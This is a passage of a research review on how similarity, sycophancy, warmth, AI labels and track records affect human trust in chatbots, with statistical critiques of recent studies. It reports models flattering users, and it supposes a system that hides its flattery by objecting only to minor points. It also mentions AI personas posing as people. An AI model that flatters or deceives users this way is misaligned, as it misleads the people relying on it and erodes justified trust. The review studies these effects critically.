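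Narayanan and colleagues found that the similar AI's advantage didn't come from participants perceiving it as similar. They attribute it to the values that the recommendations displayed. A simpler explanation may be that the two AIs disagree with a person on different cases. An AI that shares her values will mostly disagree with her where she is unsure, whereas an AI with different values will also disagree where she finds the answer obvious. She would then defer to the similar AI more often even if she trusted both equally. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the two AIs on the same disagreements.

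### Group membership and background

People also treat members of their own group as similar, even when they know nothing else about them. In an experiment by Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), German participants judged the same robot more favourably when it had a German name and origin than when it had Turkish ones.

Oh and colleagues gave a chatbot a life story to suit each user. They recruited 210 Americans to discuss a real career worry with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and analysed data from 170 of them. After a short chat about the participant's worry, the system wrote five fictional characters who had faced the same problem, and the participant picked one to talk to. A computer science student worried about finding research work might be offered a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to enter the field. The chatbot then spoke from the chosen character's invented experience.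 One character claimed to have won a promotion by becoming more visible to upper management.

A second group talked to a chatbot without a character, and a third to one that made brief, general remarks about its own feelings or preferences. Participants then rated the conversation on seven-point scales:

| Average rating | No character | General self-disclosure | Invented character |
|---|---|---|---|
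| Relevant to me | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| Bond with the agent | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |
| Engagement | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.56 |
| Wish to continue in future | 4.15 | 4.03 | 4.82 |

The effect on relevance was medium-sized (r = 0.42 against either of the other groups), and the effect on the feeling of a bond was somewhat smaller. The trend in people's wish to continue was not significant after correction for multiple tests. General self-disclosure had little effect by itself, so the chatbot needed to have something in common with the user. Even so, the average bond with the invented character was only just above the middle of the scale.

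Users also confided more in the invented character. After it disclosed something personal, they did the same in their next message 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent after its other messages. General self-disclosure showed no such difference (43 and 45 per cent). Social penetration theory predicts roughly this pattern, but another language model did the scoring, and both sides may disclose more on some topics.

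These users had just chosen the character from a menu, and the questionnaire called it "this virtual agent". They can hardly have believed that it had a career, so similarity can increase rapport even when people don't believe it is real. But choosing the character may also have increased rapport, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, because people often prefer what they have picked themselves. Oh and colleagues let only this group choose, and they didn't measure trust.

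The case would be different if an AI hid that it was an AI, as in a covert experiment with invented personas on a web forum, because readers could believe the personas' stories.

### Is unlikeness what holds trust back?

If people trust what resembles them, they might distrust AI because it is unlike them. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, tested this with 247 teams of two, mostly students. One member played a designer and the other a software developer, and they planned a fitness app together by text chat. In some teams the developer was presented as an AI, but a human participant always played the part. All the developers had practised writing in the same businesslike way, so the two kinds of team differed mainly in the label.

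The designers rated their teammate's trustworthiness and similarity after the first round of work, and their trust in the teammate after the second. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI label lowered perceived trustworthiness by 0.19 on a five-point scale. It lowered perceived similarity by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. A one-point increase in perceived trustworthiness went with 0.69 more trust, and a one-point increase in similarity with 0.22 more. To find how much trust was lost by each route, one multiplies the two steps:

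through trustworthiness: −0.19 × 0.69 ≈ −0.13

through similarity: −0.09 × 0.22 ≈ −0.02

The other 0.10 of the 0.25 drop came through neither route. Designers trusted teammates more when they felt similar to them, but the AI label barely changed how similar they felt, so a lack of similarity can't explain much of the lost trust in these teams. A developer who gave an AI its users' tastes and opinions might gain some trust, but most of the drop would remain.

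The result is fragile, however. The 95 per cent interval for the loss through trustworthiness runs from −0.26 to almost zero. In the paper's table of simple correlations, the label is almost unrelated to perceived trustworthiness (0.01), so the difference appears only in the fuller model. Designers who thought a teammate trustworthy also usually thought her similar (the two ratings correlated at 0.70), so it is hard to tell which impression accounted for the result.

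The developers who played the AI knew that their partner was human, but they rated that partner as less similar to themselves (3.75 against 4.04) and less trustworthy (3.90 against 4.10) than the other developers rated theirs. Being told to act as a machine apparently made them feel more distant. If they also wrote more distantly, the designers may have been reacting to their writing as well as to the AI label.

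Georganta and Ulfert then ran 106 teams of three, in some of which the developer was a supposed AI. The label made no significant difference to trust. The other two members' confidence in the developer's competence and reliability averaged 3.93 with the AI label and 3.95 without it. Their affective trust averaged 3.21 with the label and 3.44 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both kinds of team, perceived similarity was again associated with greater trust.

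In both experiments, a human was behind the supposed AI. This isolates the effect of the label well, but it means the "AI" had a student's sense of what students want from a fitness app. Teammates might find a real AI system less like themselves, or more like themselves if it had adapted to them.

### Agreement on demand

Language models can adapt to users most easily by agreeing with them. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it tells users what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. If agreement builds trust as other forms of similarity do, a sycophantic model should gain trust from almost anyone.

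Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict described in writing and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was sycophantic or not. After sycophantic replies, people were surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

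The experiment compared the agreeing model with one that withheld approval, and people dislike hearing that they may be at fault. It is therefore unclear how much agreement raised trust and how much its absence lowered it. But a user who can choose between the two models faces the same comparison and will presumably go back to the one she preferred.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. They thought the chatbots that agreed were unbiased and the ones that challenged them were highly biased. Impartiality is part of what people mean by integrity, so a system that lacks integrity may improve its reputation for it by agreeing with users.

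But sycophancy can also reduce people's trust in a model. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had people answer factual questions with either the standard ChatGPT or a version built to be sycophantic, and let them stop using it after a while. The group with the sycophantic version said they trusted it less, and they relied on it less. The answers to these questions can be looked up, unlike the answer to a personal question such as whether someone was right to walk out of her sister's wedding.

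The effect of agreement on trust can depend on how friendly the AI is. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied a chatbot's friendliness and sycophancy separately, with 224 participants. Agreeing with users made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made a less friendly one seem more genuine and raised trust, perhaps because people don't expect flattery from someone brusque. This suggests that social cues don't simply add up, and that a chatbot that is warm and constantly agrees might earn less trust than one that agrees without being warm.

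Together, these experiments suggest that a chatbot gains trust by agreeing with users when they can't easily check what it says and don't suspect a motive. But the experiments differ in topic, chatbot and measure, so testing this idea requires an experiment that varies both conditions directly.

### Labels and long acquaintance

How much someone should learn from an adviser's agreement depends on how often the adviser would agree even if she were wrong. Suppose an honest adviser agrees with a user 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 30 per cent of the time when she is wrong. If she begins 50 per cent sure of her view, its agreement should make her 75 per cent sure (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)). A complete sycophant agrees whether she is right or wrong, so its agreement should leave her 50 per cent sure.

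People seem to infer less from agreement when it comes from an AI. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments in which 2,604 participants judged human and artificial moral advisers. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser. They apparently took agreement with a human as a sign of shared values, but saw agreement with an AI as partly a coincidence. The content of the advice may also matter. In preliminary results from *Following AI or Humans?*, people overrode rule-based ethical advice more often when it came from an AI than from a human, but treated empathy-based advice from the two about equally.

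The label doesn't remove the benefit of flattery, however. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, which added a third experiment and had 2,405 participants in all, Cheng and colleagues report that the effects persisted after controlling for whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply. People may be wary of AI advisers in general and still prefer one that takes their side.

It is less clear whether such trust lasts, because almost all of these experiments lasted at most a single session. In principle, a user should detect a flatterer. If she is right half the time, the honest adviser in the example agrees with her in 60 per cent of cases, and the chance that it agrees ten times in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A complete sycophant always agrees. If she first thought the two kinds of adviser equally likely, ten agreements in a row should make her more than 99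 per cent sure that she has a sycophant.

But if she believes that she is right nine times out of ten, rather than half the time, she will expect an honest adviser to agree with her 84 per cent of the time. Ten agreements in a row would then have a 17 per cent chance, and she should be only 85 per cent sure that it is flattering her. So the people who most need to notice the flattery are the slowest to do so, and if flattery makes people surer of themselves, as Cheng and colleagues found, it also becomes harder to notice. A more skilful system could avoid suspicion by agreeing about whatever matters to the user and occasionally objecting to something minor, such as her choice of font.

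## Experiments on warmth and on knowing that the partner is an AI

A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything its user says. Good intentions and a friendly manner usually go together in a person, but a machine can easily have one without the other. Experiments that change what people believe about an AI's intentions have produced quite different results from experiments that change how it talks.

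### What people think the AI wants

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied the other player's stated intentions. They had 400 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation, play one round of the trust game. Each participant picked another player from a list of Player A to Player H, then read a three-sentence description of that player. Participants read that the player was either a human or an AI agent, had a skill of 1/10 or 10/10 at the game, and was either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". They then decided how many of 10 tokens to send.

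| Average tokens sent | To a human | To an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Player wants what's best for the participant | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Player wants what's best for itself | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Overall, people sent less to the AI than to the human (4.89 tokens against 5.58), but the whole difference came from self-interested partners. Good intentions added 2.85 tokens to what people sent an AI and 1.46 to what they sent a human. High skill added only 0.67, and this effect didn't differ significantly between humans and AI.

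Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted nearly the reverse, with warmth mattering more for humans and competence more for AI. They now suggest that people fear AI systems with goals of their own. That may be right, but they didn't measure fear, and the evidence for the extra penalty is not strong (p = 0.04, for a pattern they hadn't predicted).

Participants may have sent more to the selfish human than to the selfish AI because they expected the human to return something. Most people feel bad about keeping everything, even if they are selfish, but a program that maximizes its own tokens will presumably keep them all. If participants reasoned like this, they weren't prejudiced against AI but took the description more literally when it was about a machine. Kindness towards humans seems a less likely explanation, because participants would then also have sent more to the well-meaning human than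 to the well-meaning AI, and they didn't.

The experiment tested a strong form of warmth, because the experimenters told participants what the player wanted. Someone using a real chatbot has to guess this from its behaviour and from what she knows of the company behind it. To check that the descriptions had worked, Samson and Zaleskiewicz averaged ratings of how friendly and how trustworthy the player seemed, so their measure of warmth already included some trust. The stakes were also tiny, with ten tokens worth ten pence.

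### An average difference close to zero

Other experiments mostly haven't found that people trust machines less. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either another person or an artificial agent, such as a chatbot, a robot or a virtual character. It included a study only if the two partners performed equally well. In one study, participants gave an impromptu speech and got feedback from a robot or a person. Both followed the same script, and the person had practised speaking at the robot's pace.

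The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A minus sign means the agent did worse than the human.

| Response to the partner | Studies | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust reported in questionnaires | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
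| Competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Generous or helpful behaviour | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

Neither difference in trust was statistically significant, but a study with too little data can miss a real difference. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared how likely the data were if there was no difference with how likely they were if there was one. The behavioural data were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference, which is fairly strong evidence that there is none. The questionnaire data were less than three times as likely, so people may well report slightly less trust in machines.

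By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the gap that Samson and Zaleskiewicz found was about 0.2 standard deviations overall and about 0.4 for self-interested players. These figures can be correct even if the average across experiments is close to zero, because the pooled results varied far more than chance would produce. Zhou and colleagues attribute 61 per cent of the variation in behavioural trust to real differences between the results. If AI lost 0.4 standard deviations of trust in a quarter of experiments and gained 0.1 in the rest, the average would be about −0.03, even though no experiment had that result.

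Samson and Zaleskiewicz found both results in their trust game, since the gap was zero when the AI meant well. If most of the pooled experiments used agents that seemed helpful or neutral, they should have found no gap either, but this is a guess. Zhou and colleagues recorded whether each task was cooperative or oppositional, which is related to what the partner wants, but they report that such features had little influence on the trust results.

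Contact with the partner may also matter. People who were only asked to imagine an interaction thought the agent would be worse at things like understanding and caring about their needs. There was no significant difference in studies with a real-time interaction. The participants of Samson and Zaleskiewicz did not talk with the other player, so they may have relied on their general ideas about AI.

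The pooled studies are also old for this field. Zhou and colleagues searched for them in February 2024, and no study of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that compose their own text) met their criteria. The average therefore comes from studies of scripted characters, older robots and machines that a hidden person controlled. Few of the studies involved more than one meeting.

Across these studies, people liked the agents less than the humans and thought them less competent, but trusted them about as much. This is some evidence against the idea that people trust whatever they like. If one standard deviation of liking added half a standard deviation of trust, the gap in likeability alone should have lowered trust by 0.18 standard deviations, which is outside the interval for behaviour. This comparison is approximate, because mostly different studies measured liking and trust, and people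 may also think that machines have compensating advantages. Participants were also much less generous to agents than to humans, and the money people send in a trust game is partly a gift. If they sent equal sums to both, they may therefore have trusted the agents slightly more.

### A friendly manner

Changing how a chatbot talks can make people feel closer to it. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) compares chatbots with different levels of warmth, competence and empathy. People rated their closeness to the warmest version 0.76 points higher than to the least warm. Competence raised closeness by 0.41 points at its highest level and 0.51 at its middle level, so a chatbot may gain some closeness just by being good at its job. Empathy added roughly a quarter of a point, whether the chatbot seemed to share people's feelings or only to understand them.

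Closeness is different from trust, though, and researchers testing whether a friendly manner increases trust usually rely only on what participants report. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 recent experiments on design and trust. Of these, 24 used only self-report, two measured only behaviour, and seven combined self-report with another measure. Twelve of the 33 papers didn't define trust.

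Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used both questions and money in their studies, the first of which examined what makes a chatbot seem human. In it, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, knowing that it was an AI. When the researchers asked directly, 75 per cent rated it at least somewhat conscious. But when people explained in their own words why it had or hadn't seemed human, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, and the same was true of warmth. They more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), whether it understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent).

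The researchers then tested these features in a second study with 2,400 people in six countries. They varied the chatbot's design and its social behaviour. The human-like version had a name, such as Alex, and a picture of a person, wrote informally and replied at varying speeds. The sociable version was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the plain version kept to facts and the task. Each participant chatted with one of the four combinations and knew that it was an AI.

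People who talked to the chatbot with both changes rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than people who talked to the one with neither. They also sent more messages, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. But in the trust game they entrusted it with almost exactly the same amount of money (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). The sample was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

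A few minutes of friendly talk may have failed to raise trust because people didn't think the human-like chatbot was any more competent, or that its goals were any closer to their own. By contrast, a single sentence about good intentions almost doubled the sum that Samson and Zaleskiewicz's participants sent to an AI. People seem, reasonably, to treat a friendly manner as poor evidence of what a machine will do with their money.

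The averages also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, the human-like versions increased reported trust, engagement and the feeling that the AI was a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but no sociable behaviour reduced reported trust and the wish to use the AI again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of human-like design depend on culture, and suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity.

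The evidence for this is thin, as they partly acknowledge by calling the country results exploratory. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations. They also made 108 comparisons (six outcomes for three versions in six countries), so about five would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance alone. Although the paper describes the increase in human-likeness as reliable across the countries, the version with both changes seemed significantly more human only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. If the design didn't make the chatbot seem more human in Japan, it is hard to say that Japanese participants trusted it less because it seemed human.

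### Close to an AI, or to a person who doesn't exist

Knowing that the partner is an AI may limit what its warmth can achieve. Researchers test this by keeping the words the same and changing who people believe wrote them. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) did this with 492 students at German universities for their paper *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*.

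The researchers used a shortened version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering the same questions. Participants answered eight questions by text and read their partner's answer after each one. Some got small talk, and others got more personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost overlapping.

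The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance and added short random delays so that the partner would seem to be typing. Six students had written the human answers in a laboratory. The AI answers came from PaLM 2, a Google language model that was already outdated when the paper appeared. The researchers had instructed it in one sentence to invent six students and answer as each of them.

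In the first experiment, all participants believed that their partner was human. After the personal questions, they felt closer to the AI's invented students than to the real ones (4.48 versus 3.85 on the nine-point scale). After small talk, the real students scored slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the real students to score higher in both cases, and by more when the questions were personal.

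Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better because it disclosed more. They counted words that referred to the writer, to emotions or to other people, and the AI's answers scored 38, compared with 32 for the students'. Participants felt closer to partners who scored higher (a correlation of 0.24), and they disclosed slightly more to the AI than to the students. This fits social penetration theory, in which one person's disclosure encourages the other's. Embarrassment may also keep a real student from telling a stranger about her worst memory, but it didn't limit the AI's answers.

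But the AI's answers may have differed from the students' in other ways, such as being better written. Since the AI partners scored higher on both disclosure and closeness, the two would be correlated at about 0.14 even if disclosure had no effect of its own. That value falls within the 95 per cent interval for the reported correlation, 0.09 to 0.38. Each side also had only six writers, and the students couldn't respond to anything the participant said. A person trying to make friends would presumably do better than the students did.

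The second experiment used only the personal questions and varied the label. Half the participants believed that they were talking to a human and half that they were talking to an AI, and in each half some read the students' answers and some the AI's. The averages for people who believed in an AI partner don't appear separately in the paper's text, but one can work them out approximately from the other averages:

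| Average closeness, personal questions | Believed the partner was human | Believed the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students wrote the answers | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| AI wrote the answers | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

Overall, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72. People who believed their partner was an AI still moved up the scale by about one point during the exchange, compared with 1.21 for those who believed their partner was human. So only about 0.18 of the final gap of 0.45 appeared during the eight personal questions, and the rest was there before they began. The label seems to have worked mainly by lowering people's expectations.

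People who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words compared with 198. Kleinert and colleagues take this as a sign of lower motivation and suggest that it reduced closeness. But feeling less close could equally have led people to write less.

According to the paper's title, AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". In the table, the AI's advantage does disappear under the AI label, but the test of whether the label changed the size of the advantage was not significant (p = 0.155). The experiment therefore can't establish the claim, though it may be true.

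The experiment also can't show whether closeness led to trust. Participants played a trust game for real money after the conversation, but the researchers left out the results because 47 per cent of participants sent the maximum, which hides differences between groups. A comparison of the groups would still have been useful, even if it was not very sensitive, because more than half the participants sent less than the maximum.

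### Does the label always matter?

An experiment on dating profiles found no effect of the label. Szczuka, Mühl, Ebner and Dubé (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, showed 307 people a possible partner's answers to ten personal questions. A language model had written all of them, but some participants thought that the partner was human and others that it was an AI. The label made no significant difference to how close people felt or how interested they were. Their reactions depended more on whether the answers seemed good and human-like. (They may also have decided that an answer was human-like because they enjoyed it.)

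This result conflicts less with that of Kleinert and colleagues than it seems to. Their label effect was about 0.25 standard deviations, and if the dating experiment divided its participants evenly between the labels, it had roughly a 40 per cent chance of missing an effect of that size. The tasks also differed. The dating participants only had to read a profile, while the German students had to write about their own lives to a partner who might be a machine.

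Researchers have found that labels have a similar effect on how people perceive empathy. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) summarises an experiment in which people received replies from a human or an AI, with labels that were sometimes false. The AI's replies seemed more supportive and responsive than the human ones, but people felt more heard and understood when they believed that a human had replied. When every label was true, this belief cancelled the AI's advantage, and people felt equally heard by both.

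The closeness experiment gives almost the same result if we compare only the conditions with true labels. Real students labelled as human scored 3.85, and the AI labelled as an AI scored about 3.7. In both experiments, the AI wrote better replies but lost about as much from being labelled an AI as it gained from them. An operator who wanted users to feel close to a chatbot would therefore gain by presenting it as a person, by about three-quarters of a point in the closeness experiment. Operators of better models may not need to pretend, if the replies improve and the penalty for the label stays the same. But the penalty could grow if people come to assume that warm words take a machine little effort.

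The AI label may matter less when people want expertise rather than sympathy. Zhou and colleagues mention a study in which participants could tell a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still preferred the model's. Someone who wants to get out of a lease needs correct advice and has little reason to care whether the adviser feels anything, while someone whose father has just died may want another person to know about it.

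### When a warmer model is less accurate

Training a chatbot to be warmer may also change how much trust it deserves. Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model for warmth can lower its accuracy. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested human-like design without such training, by only giving the model different instructions.

Users might not notice when training a chatbot to be warmer makes it less accurate. Suppose a user checks a chatbot's answers unless she thinks at least 85 per cent of them are right. The chatbot answers 90 per cent of her questions correctly, and she knows roughly how accurate it is, so she doesn't check. The company then trains it to be warmer, and its accuracy falls to 80 per cent. If she still thinks it is as accurate as before, she will go on accepting its answers without checking, and will get twice as many wrong ones (20 in a hundred instead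 of 10). The warmth hasn't increased her trust, but her trust is now too high because the chatbot has become less accurate.

Warmth can do harm even if it doesn't make a user trust the AI more, though more trust would widen the gap between how often she thinks the AI is right and how often it is. Experiments that measure only whether warmth raises trust will therefore miss part of the problem. Researchers would also need to test the accuracy of the warm and plain versions on the same questions, and ask users to estimate how often each is right.

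## Trials of repeated contact: familiarity and shared history

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, which is hardly enough time to get to know someone, though it is enough to like them. A person who talks to the same chatbot every day for a month gets used to it, learns something about how often it is right, and may come to feel they have a relationship with it. These three things usually develop together, but they don't have to. Commuters are familiar with a ticket machine but have no relationship with it. An editor may know from years of clean copy that a writer is reliable without ever having met her. Two old school friends may be very close even if they have never seen each other work.

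Of these, only the relationship is a social means of gaining trust. A record of good answers is evidence of ability, while familiarity isn't evidence of anything, though exposure may make people slightly fonder of the machine. To test the relationship separately, researchers have to let everyone use a chatbot equally often and vary only how it treats people or what it remembers about them. Several recent trials come close to this. Separate, shorter experiments test the effect of the chatbot's record.

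### Learning from right and wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely trust follows a record of right and wrong answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got 49 per cent right on average. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. For each student, the model was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, and the student saw the correct answer after each of these conversations. On the fifth question, the model argued against the student's original answer.

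The adviser with the perfect record persuaded 95 per cent of students to switch answers on the fifth question, the half-right adviser persuaded 80 per cent, and the adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions persuaded 61 per cent. The students had been very unsure about this question, so about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, but even the adviser that had always been wrong did better than that.

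A later experiment with 420 students made the final question harder for the adviser. It chose one that the student had answered correctly and with about 95 per cent confidence, so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer. It also showed the correct answers to only some of the students. Among those who had a conversation with the adviser, these shares gave up their correct answer:

| The adviser's first four answers | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who did not |
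|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference in the last column could be due to chance. After four conversations, students who never saw the correct answers had apparently learned nothing useful about whether to follow the adviser. Another experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, had the same result on questions they were unsure about (90 per cent persuaded after a perfect record and 89 per cent after a very poor one).

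The 67 per cent is the more worrying figure for anyone who relies on an adviser's record, because four good answers were enough for the adviser to talk two-thirds of students out of something they had known. This resembles, on a small scale, the betrayal in the repeated trust game, where a trustee behaves well until it can gain more by stopping.

Students' trust in the adviser started high and fell when it made mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out suspicious and come to trust the adviser as it proved itself. In the first experiment, the adviser that was always right won 80 per cent of its disagreements on the first question, before it had any record, and 95 per cent on the fourth. For the adviser that was right half the time, the figure fell from 77 to 54 per cent. The instructions called the adviser only "an advisor" and didn't say it was an AI, so the high starting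 point may partly reflect trust in any advice an experimenter provides.

The effect of the track record probably didn't depend on a personal bond. Some students in the larger experiment got a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" instead of a conversation. The hint was much less persuasive, but its record mattered in a similar way. Among students who got feedback, 25 per cent followed the hint after four right ones and 6 per cent after four wrong ones.

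Students were worse at working out why an adviser had been wrong. After the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), so they had learned little from its failures about whether it lacked ability or integrity. The distinction matters because an adviser that makes mistakes may still be worth consulting with some checking, whereas one that tries to mislead should be dropped.

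Outside a laboratory, users don't learn the correct answer after every conversation, so they are slow to notice when a chatbot becomes less accurate. Suppose a chatbot's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent and a user checks 20 of its answers. She should now find about four mistakes instead of two. But a chatbot that is still 90 per cent accurate would make at least four mistakes in 20 answers about 13 per cent of the time, so she couldn't be confident that the accuracy had changed.

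### Trust after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to use an algorithm's forecasts after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake, possibly because they expected a machine to be perfect or believed that only a person would learn from an error.

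The students' results fit this only partly. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human advisers and found that a good record helped the AI more. The advisers had been right either always or half the time, so the result could also mean that mistakes hurt the AI more. The AI still persuaded more people overall (83 per cent against 65), but that may be because it argued better rather than because people trusted it more.

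People might react less strongly to an agent's mistakes if it has a human manner. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less, especially when people were uncertain. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared.

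So a human-like design that gains a system little trust at first may still help it keep trust later. This is not obviously good for users, because the advice in those experiments was getting worse and people who kept trusting it were making a mistake. Trust repair has the same problem. Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*, summarise an earlier experiment of theirs in which trust was more likely to recover if an agent showed empathy after a failure. An apology that explains what went wrong and what has changed gives the user a reason to try again, but sympathy alone is no evidence of whether the next answer will be right.

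Users also have to decide which system a track record belongs to. The 2025 experiment tested this by showing 392 people four on-screen agents, either all green or each a different colour. Participants had 50 seconds to type 150 random letters, which was practically impossible, and for some an agent finished the task. Participants rated a green agent before and after the task. The agent's help raised their trust, but giving the agents different colours made little difference. The good impression also spread to similar-looking agents that hadn't helped.

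This was a single short task, and colour is a weak form of identity. But if people extend credit so easily, a company's new AI system may inherit the trust that the old one earned. (The experiment tested whether people recognise individual agents. Whether they trust an agent more when it recognises *them* is a separate question, which the trials of chatbot memory address.)

### A month with a warmer or colder model

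The most informative trial of how an AI's manner affects people over time is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to a chatbot, which they knew was an AI, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

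The chatbots differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, confided in the user and showed an interest in them. A relationship-avoiding model was cold and formal. The researchers produced these differences with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations, because users can undo the usual written instructions by asking the model to behave differently.

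A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which alters it. The last layer's numbers determine which words are likely to come next. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length. At one chosen layer, the researchers add a multiple of it to the model's own list, h:

new list = h + λv.

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. If h were just (2, 5) and v were (4, −2), a dose of 0.5 would change h to (4, 4), and a dose of −0.5 would change it to (0, 6). At a dose of zero, the model behaves as usual.

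To find v, the researchers used other language models to write thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one cold. A computer then searched for a v that made the warm replies likelier and the cold ones less likely. It judged each candidate by a score:

log [P(warm with v) / P(warm without v)] − log [P(cold with v) / P(cold without v)].

A vector that changed nothing would score zero. One that doubled the probability of the warm reply and halved that of the cold one would score log 2 − log ½, or log 4. The search also required subtracting v to have the opposite effect, so that the same vector could make the model warmer or colder. The researchers trained 32 vectors at various layers of two models and chose one that greatly changed the model's manner without making its replies incoherent. This vector worked at layer 31 of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

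A test with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering dose rose. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, for example to talk like a close friend, its behaviour moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, whereas models following written instructions moved by about four.

The vector may have changed more than warmth. When the researchers raised the dose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, the model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 per cent. People who seemed to be responding to warmth may have been responding partly to agreement.

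Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of five doses, from −1 to 1. They also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or debates about British policy) and whether the model had memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Engagement ratings had fallen by about 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and risen by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so more than half of the change came from the rise. Mere exposure would explain the rise but not the fall. People never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful. The difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points, well within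 chance.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and people liked the model less at the full dose, perhaps because a machine that claims a childhood or dwells on its feelings seems false. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of about 0.3. A company that followed its users' reactions would therefore have a reason to make such a model somewhat warmer, but not as warm as possible.

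### Which of the results are about trust

The trial didn't include a standard trust scale. Its main measures of how people related to the AI are listed below, with the difference between relationship-seeking models (positive doses) and relationship-avoiding ones (negative doses), averaged over the month. These differences are between groups and don't show increases over time.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Closest concept | Difference |
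|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | Liking | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | Judged ability | +0.2 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts with it | Trust | +2.5 |
| Wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, and using its information or advice | Reliance, mixed with attachment | +2.7 |
| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | Closeness | +10.3 |
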